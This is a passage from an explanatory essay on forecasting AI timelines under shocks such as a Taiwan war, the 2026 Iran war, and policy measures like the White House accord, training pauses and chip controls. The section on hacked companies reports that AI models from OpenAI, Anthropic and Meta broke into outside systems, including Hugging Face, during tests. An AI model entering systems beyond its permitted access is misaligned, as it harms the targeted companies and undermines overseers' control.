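The delay from a supply shock also depends on how companies use their remaining chips. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks while continuing other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the delay. Companies that lost access to new chips could likewise protect their most promising research by cutting back on other uses. They could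 do so only for a limited time, because they also need chips to serve customers, whose payments help fund the research.

### Can a war speed up a technology?

Governments at war spend heavily on technologies they expect to use, and the Second World War provides evidence of how much this spending can lower production costs. In peacetime, costs usually fall as factories make more of a product, but lower prices also attract more buyers, so it's hard to tell which is the cause. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) separates the two using American war production, because the armed forces ordered aircraft and ships for the war whatever was happening to their cost. The paper attributes roughly half of the fall in costs to growing production experience and the other half to a trend that would have continued anyway.

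Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, found that the places and technologies that received more wartime research money produced more patents for decades afterwards. This is good evidence that a war can change what a country invents, but it is less useful for dating an AI milestone because many of the gains came after the war.

The Second World War made particular weapons cheaper, but the economic historian Alexander Field (2022) argues in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* that it set back productivity in American manufacturing as a whole. Firms had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products and often ran short of materials.

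The comparison with AI is weakest on the supply side. American factories were out of the enemy's reach in the 1940s, and the government could build more of them, whereas in a Taiwan war the most important chip factories would be in the war zone. More demand for chips would lower their cost only after someone had built new factories, which would need lithography machines that were already scarce.

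A government could get round the shortage for a while by taking control of existing chips. If a country's computing power is split among several companies, pooling it would give one project a sudden increase, possibly larger than a year of normal growth. AI 2027 described China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project concluded in August that this had probably not happened. It still considers 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power. A country can pool its computing power only once, and researchers forced into a single secret programme might work less well than they did as competitors.

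It is also unclear whether a war would set back the United States or China more. Both depend heavily on Taiwan for chips, and Washington would almost certainly stop selling chips to China once a war began. According to the Taiwan essay, the United States might therefore keep much of its lead. China's own factories would probably keep running unless someone bombed them, although their chips aren't yet competitive. China could also use the threat of a blockade to gain access to Taiwanese chips without fighting, which would speed up Chinese AI. If leaders on either side came to see AI as decisive during the war, they might attack each other's chip factories and data centres. The essay notes that enough sabotage could delay AGI significantly.

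Forecasters who have considered the question mostly expect a delay. The Manifold market on it gave an acceleration a chance of only 18%.

### What the 2026 Iran war tested

The Iran war has disrupted energy, shipping and investment in the Gulf since the end of February, but AI progress has not visibly slowed. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April, about five weeks after the war began, shifted both forecasters' medians for the automated coder earlier by about a year and a half. Its listed reasons include faster progress on METR's coding tests and the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue, but not the war. METR estimated in the autumn that progress at Anthropic had doubled, when the Strait of Hormuz was still closed.

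One likely explanation is that most AI data centres are far from the Gulf. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power of the AI supercomputers that Epoch tracks. American power stations burn mostly American gas. Energy would also have to become very expensive before a company stopped running chips it had already bought.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that speed matters far more than power prices to data-centre builders. A year's delay costs more than 5% of a project's value, so a company should be willing to pay at least twice the American price for electricity to open a data centre one year sooner. The United States and the United Arab Emirates lead Carnegie's ranking of places to build, largely because big projects there move fastest. If war slowed Emirati projects by 18 months, the Emirates would fall to fourth. This delay is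 hypothetical, but it illustrates why a Gulf war need not reduce data-centre construction worldwide by much, because investors can build their next data centre in Finland or Canada.

Helium was a more direct threat to chips. Factories use it to cool silicon wafers, and Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's supply, which it ships through the strait. Even so, the IMF raised its forecasts for South Korea and Malaysia in October, after seven months of disruption. These forecasts cover whole economies, so individual factories could still have had shortages, but a collapse in chip production would probably have lowered them.

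Since investment in AI also held up, forecasters should lower their estimates of the delay from a war that raises energy prices but does not disrupt chip factories. They have much less reason to lower them for a war over Taiwan, because the industry could not quickly move its chip production to another country.

### A range for the delay

The estimates above give a rough range for the delay. If AI progresses at half its normal speed while chips are short and then returns to normal, a 20-month shortage would delay a distant milestone by ten months, and a three-year shortage would delay it by 18 months. A milestone that was six months away when war broke out would arrive six months late in either shortage, because it would come before the shortage ended. Half speed is a compromise, because software's large share of progress suggests a smaller slowdown and the need for experiments suggests a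 larger one.

The delays in the next table are averages over all possible futures, including those in which war never comes or comes too late to cause a delay. The yearly risks are implied by the Manifold odds and by the lowest forecast that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected. The first milestone date is one of the November estimates for a superhuman AI researcher, and the second is close to Lifland's January 2035 median for top-expert-dominating AI.

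| Yearly risk of war | Due September 2027, any of the three shortages | Due end of 2034, 20-month shortage | Due end of 2034, three-year shortage | Due end of 2034, 15-year shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 days | 2 months | 3.5 months | 11 months |
| 12% | 12 days | 6 months | 10 months | 2.8 years |

For people who expect a superhuman AI researcher next year, the risk of war hardly changes the overall forecast, which depends far more on whether METR's estimate is right. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved by about a year between August and November because of new evidence about AI itself, a bigger change than in any column but the last. For people who still expect the decisive milestone in the 2030s, leaving out the risk of war over Taiwan could put the forecast off by several months to almost a year, and by more if the 15-year estimate is right.

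If 18% of wars brought the milestone forward by as much as the others delayed it, every average in the table would fall by about a third. The calculation also ignores that a chip shortage in 2033 should do less harm than one next year, and correcting for this would lower the later figures. The invasion odds probably don't cover a blockade, and including one would raise the figures. A forecaster who thinks a long blockade is as likely as an invasion, and would do the same damage, should start from roughly twice the yearly risk.

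## Forecasting AI policy when a shock could change it

A single law could delay AI as much as a war over Taiwan would. But forecasters can't extrapolate laws the way they extrapolate computing power, because most policies hardly change for years and then change a lot at once, often after an accident or a scandal. A forecast of "no change" is therefore right in most years but badly wrong in the few when policy changes a lot. Agencies that hold current law fixed, as the Congressional Budget Office does, leave readers to judge the risk that the law will change.

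### Quiet years and sudden jumps

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In *Policy Punctuations* (1998), they and James True measured it in the US federal budget. They pooled the yearly percentage changes in the inflation-adjusted amount Congress authorised for each spending category from 1947 to 1995. Most changes were tiny, a few were huge, and moderate ones were rarer than in a bell curve, the rough shape to expect if budgets responded smoothly to many small pressures.

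Statisticians measure this shape with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a hypothetical budget's annual changes had a standard deviation of 2% in 95% of years and 20% in the other 5%, their kurtosis would be about 42. A forecaster who fitted a bell curve with the same overall spread would expect a change of more than 20% once in 24,000 years, but such changes would happen about once in 63 years.

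Researchers have since found the same shape in many other series, including election results and stock returns. The pattern is more extreme in institutions where decisions are harder to make, so a legislature with many veto points should show longer quiet periods and larger jumps than a market.

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, explain the pattern by how political attention moves between topics. Politicians can deal with only a few problems at a time, so they underreact to most warnings and then overreact to the one that finally gets their attention. For example, the need for safety rules might grow by one unit a year, while Congress acts only when the law has fallen eight units behind. An accident that adds three units of pressure would produce a law in the fifth year but not in the second, so an accident's severity alone is a poor guide to the response.

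Budget changes often come in a series rather than as a single jump followed by calm. In 2024 Segal and Baumgartner found that almost 65% of budget changes belong to series lasting four years or more, and that 21% of the growing series account for 80% of the increases. A first change may therefore make further changes more likely. Budgets also differ from AI rules because governments revise them every year, whether or not anyone is paying attention, while a legislature can ignore a new technology indefinitely. The budget studies are good evidence that large policy changes are more common than a calm record suggests, but they can't be used to predict when the next one will happen.

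### Which events lead to action?

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied accidents in *After Disaster* (1997) and defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. Its damage also falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of it at about the same time. He called these events "potential" because many change nothing.

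Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and testimony to Congress. Hurricanes had less influence on the national agenda than their damage would suggest, because few organised groups were pressing for a particular hurricane policy, whereas oil spills had such groups. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law, having failed to agree on one for well over a decade. President George H. W. Bush signed it in August 1990, 17 months after the spill, so a forecaster who allowed only six months for a response would have recorded no response.

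His study covers four kinds of hazard in one country, and more attention in Congress doesn't always produce a law. A forecaster who lists accidents from memory will also overestimate how responsive governments are, because people remember the *Exxon Valdez* partly for the law that followed it.

### A rate for policy change

These findings suggest splitting a policy forecast into three estimates: the yearly rate of triggering events (λ), the chance that one of them leads to the action in question (q), and the yearly rate at which governments take that action without any such event (β). If the rates are constant and events are independent, the chance of action within t years is

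P(action) = 1 − e^(−(λq + β)t).

The following numbers are illustrative. A serious AI accident happens once every two years on average, each has a 20% chance of leading to a binding law, and Congress passes such a law for other reasons at a rate of 2% a year. Over three years, the chance of a law is 1 − e^(−0.36) = 30%.

| What the forecaster assumes | Chance of a law within three years |
|---|---|
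| No accidents | 6% |
| Accidents at the expected rate | 30% |
| An accident has just happened, and others may follow | 44% |
| Every accident leads to a law | 79% |

The chance of action is usually the weakest of the three estimates, and experience can raise or lower it. A forecaster might give even odds that q is 5% or 35%. After three accidents without a law, Bayes' rule lowers the average from 20% to 12%, because Congress is probably harder to move than the forecaster's initial average implied. But if pressure builds as Jones and Baumgartner's theory implies, each ignored accident makes the next one more likely to lead to a law. A forecaster can look for signs of growing pressure, such as draft bills that are gaining support, before deciding which effect is stronger.

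### From hacked companies to a White House accord

In July 2026, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI found a second problem while investigating the attack. For months, it had been training models with access to what was in effect a shared message board. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems during tests. Meta reported an incident of its own in early August.

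In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI progress (AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). OpenAI acknowledged in a statement that the world might one day need to do this (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed the idea two days earlier.

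The same month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, connects this with a surge of public concern. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

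On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies also promised to ensure that their models don't hack other systems. The accord doesn't slow development or create legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the problem as largely solved, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

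On 3 December the White House followed up by announcing that the six companies would form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This fits Segal and Baumgartner's finding that changes tend to come in series, though a deadline for a voluntary promise is a small change.

### How earlier forecasts compare

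A useful forecast from early 2026 would have given the probability that the federal government would respond in a specified way within, say, six months of an AI company admitting that its model had hacked another company. No well-known forecast seems to have done this, but two older predictions can be compared with what happened.

In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 30% chance that regulation would derail AI and a 10% chance that a slowdown prompted by AI itself would. If the risk were spread evenly over the 20 years of their forecast, the chance of either happening by now would be about 8%. Neither has delayed AI on anything like the required scale, as they would have expected, so the outcome so far is almost no evidence about whether their estimates were too high. They were right that alarming but still limited AI would lead people to call for a slowdown.

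The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 came closer to the details. In it, a leaked memo about a misaligned AI reaches the *New York Times* in October 2027, the public is outraged, and the government joins the leading company in an oversight committee. The real alarm came about a year earlier, mostly from hacking incidents that the companies disclosed themselves. On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* also reported, based on a leak, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The government's response was weaker than in the scenario, since Trump said only that he was considering a ten-person safety board. The scenario gave no probability, so it can't be given a Brier score, but it named a plausible cause and the right kind of institution.

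Any scoring would have depended heavily on what counted as action.

| Action named in the question | Does the accord count? |
|---|---|
| Congress passes a law that binds leading AI developers | No |
| A federal agency imposes a new legal duty on them | No |
| Leading companies agree to slow development | No |
| The president and leading companies sign common safety commitments | Yes |

A forecaster who gave "some federal response" a 90% chance and "a binding law" a 5% chance would have done well on both questions. A 50% forecast of "regulation" would have been hard to score, because the word could mean either one.

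### Did the incidents cause the accord?

The accord followed the incidents, but other pressures on the administration also preceded it. Communities across the country were opposing new data centres, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. Both gave the administration reasons to show that it had the industry under control. The companies' leaders had publicly asked for a slowdown, and some had other means of influence. For example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Parekh also reports that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June and then restricted OpenAI's. If so, the government had begun to intervene before the first of the July incidents.

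Baumgartner and Jones found a similar problem in the history of nuclear power. Opinion had turned against it years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and utilities had already stopped ordering new plants, yet many people blame the accident for the collapse of the American nuclear industry.

To estimate how likely it is that the incidents made the difference, a forecaster has to estimate how likely an accord was without them. That chance isn't zero, since seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023 without any such incident to prompt them. If a similar accord in the autumn of 2026 had a 10% chance without the incidents and a 40% chance with them, then 30 of every 40 accords that followed incidents would not otherwise have happened, so the chance that the incidents made the difference is 75%. If data centres and the elections had already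 raised the chance of an accord without the incidents to 30%, the chance that the incidents made the difference falls to 25%.

The summer's incidents probably shaped what the companies promised, even if some accord was coming anyway. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that the incidents caused the accord itself, because a promise to stop models from hacking other systems is hard to explain without the summer's disclosures.

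Forecasters also have to decide how many events to count. After OpenAI admitted a break-in, other companies had reason to search their own records and report what they found. If forecasters treat each disclosure as an independent trigger, the government will look unresponsive, because there was only one accord after half a dozen incidents. Counting the summer's disclosures as one event makes more sense.

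### Why AI incidents aren't random accidents

A model of Congress can treat a hacking incident as an outside shock, because nothing in the model determines when an AI will break into a company. In a model of AI progress, the same incident depends partly on the progress being forecast, because more capable systems can do more damage and companies run more of them with less supervision. A forecaster who combines the two models should therefore let the incident rate, λ, rise with AI ability.

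In the illustrative example, serious accidents happened at a steady rate of 0.5 a year. If the rate instead doubled every year, from 0.5 to 1 and then 2, the chance of a law within three years would rise from 30% to 53%. Laws would come mostly in futures where AI was advancing fast. Comparing AI progress in futures with and without a law would therefore understate how much the law slowed it, just as comparing futures with and without a war can understate how much harm the war did.

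The severity of incidents matters as well as their frequency. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) advises campaigners to lobby the federal government for a pause if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack happens within six months. Meanwhile, he recommends pressuring the companies and California. A forecaster can give each size of incident its own λ and q. If incidents ten times as severe are a fifth as common but five times as likely to produce a law, the two sizes contribute equally to the forecast. A question about federal action alone would not count a Californian law that bound the same companies.

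### How much time a short delay buys

Policy can in turn change an AI timeline, though small measures seem to change it very little. Anthropic's delay is the best-documented case. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January to improve security and alignment. He says no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. In the formula's terms, Anthropic acted without a triggering event, although several such events had occurred that summer.

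Lifland's median estimate is that these six weeks will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, assuming the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and the postponed run can use those improvements.

A rough calculation, much simpler than the group's model, shows how the loss can be so small. If the next model would make research 6% faster and it arrives 42 days late, the company loses 42 × 0.06 = 2.5 days of work at the old pace, which it can make up in 2.4 days at the new one. The loss would be much larger if the next model doubled research speed.

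Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He can be right even if the delay hardly changes when the first dangerous system appears, because losing six weeks to a competitor hurts a company. The estimate also leaves out other measures. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, which could slow the company more than postponing the run does.

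Waiting periods have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Lifland estimated how much waiting periods would delay two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

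| Measure | Superhuman AI researcher | Top-expert-dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in the first two estimates) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Unlike a one-time postponement of a training run, a waiting period applies to every new model, so researchers are always working with a slightly older one. Early on, a model from two weeks ago is nearly as good as the newest. Once AI does most of the research, models improve so fast that the same two-week lag sets researchers back more, so later milestones slip further than earlier ones.

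The two sets of estimates agree well, but they come from one model, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland also assumed that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. But Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, and companies could release many small upgrades instead. If only one company waits, a competitor may reach the milestone first, in which case the world's timeline moves by less than the waiting company's.

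Some of the time gained could also be lost. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers not push perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that researchers would keep discovering better methods during the limit. When it ended, or when a company broke it, developers could use those methods to catch up very quickly. They also think later stages of training might produce a superhuman AI researcher without better pretraining. A forecaster should therefore treat a temporary limit as a delay that may shrink once the limit ends.

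In August the AI Futures Project suggested stronger measures. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they would publish, leaving 5% for improving their models. Alternatively, they might be allowed to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This second rule would slow research only to the extent that AI speeds it up, so people who disagree about how fast AI will advance might still agree on it.

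### Ten years by treaty

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a far larger delay. In its Plan A scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* compares the agreement to an arms control deal that still lets research on aligning and controlling AI advance. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction of policy. The ten-year delay would require both governments to agree to the deal and keep to it.

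To include Plan A in an overall forecast, a forecaster needs a probability of agreement. A 5% chance of a ten-year delay pushes the average arrival date of superintelligence six months later. It shifts the median less, to the date by which about 53% of the futures without an agreement have reached superintelligence. The probability is hard to estimate, even for the plan's supporters. According to Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

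Faster AI progress makes an agreement more urgent but less likely to come in time. Jurkovic thinks that without a slowdown, the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028, two years before the date in Plan A. At the illustrative rates used above, the chance of a binding law is about 62% over eight years but 9% over nine months. Those rates are for an American law, and a treaty with China would probably take longer.

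### What the chip rules might do to Moonshot

Some policies are meant to slow only one side. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in *The Business Times* (November 2026).

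This forecast is also conditional, and its condition is stricter than the rule. Officials may grant some licences, and companies without one may find ways round the rule. The people quoted may also have an interest in making the rule look harmful or futile. Even if the gap between releases doubles, Moonshot's progress may not halve, because its researchers would have twice as long to improve each model. If each release were one and a half times as large an advance as before, progress would continue at three quarters of its former pace.

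Tighter chip controls would probably have little direct effect on the date of the first superhuman AI researcher, because forecasters expect an American company to build it. The indirect effects could bring the date forward or push it back. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills to tighten the controls and argues that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. A longer lead might persuade American companies to accept a slower pace, but it might also give China less reason to trust an agreement like Plan A. The controls might also leave American companies with more chips if fewer go to data centres that serve Chinese customers.
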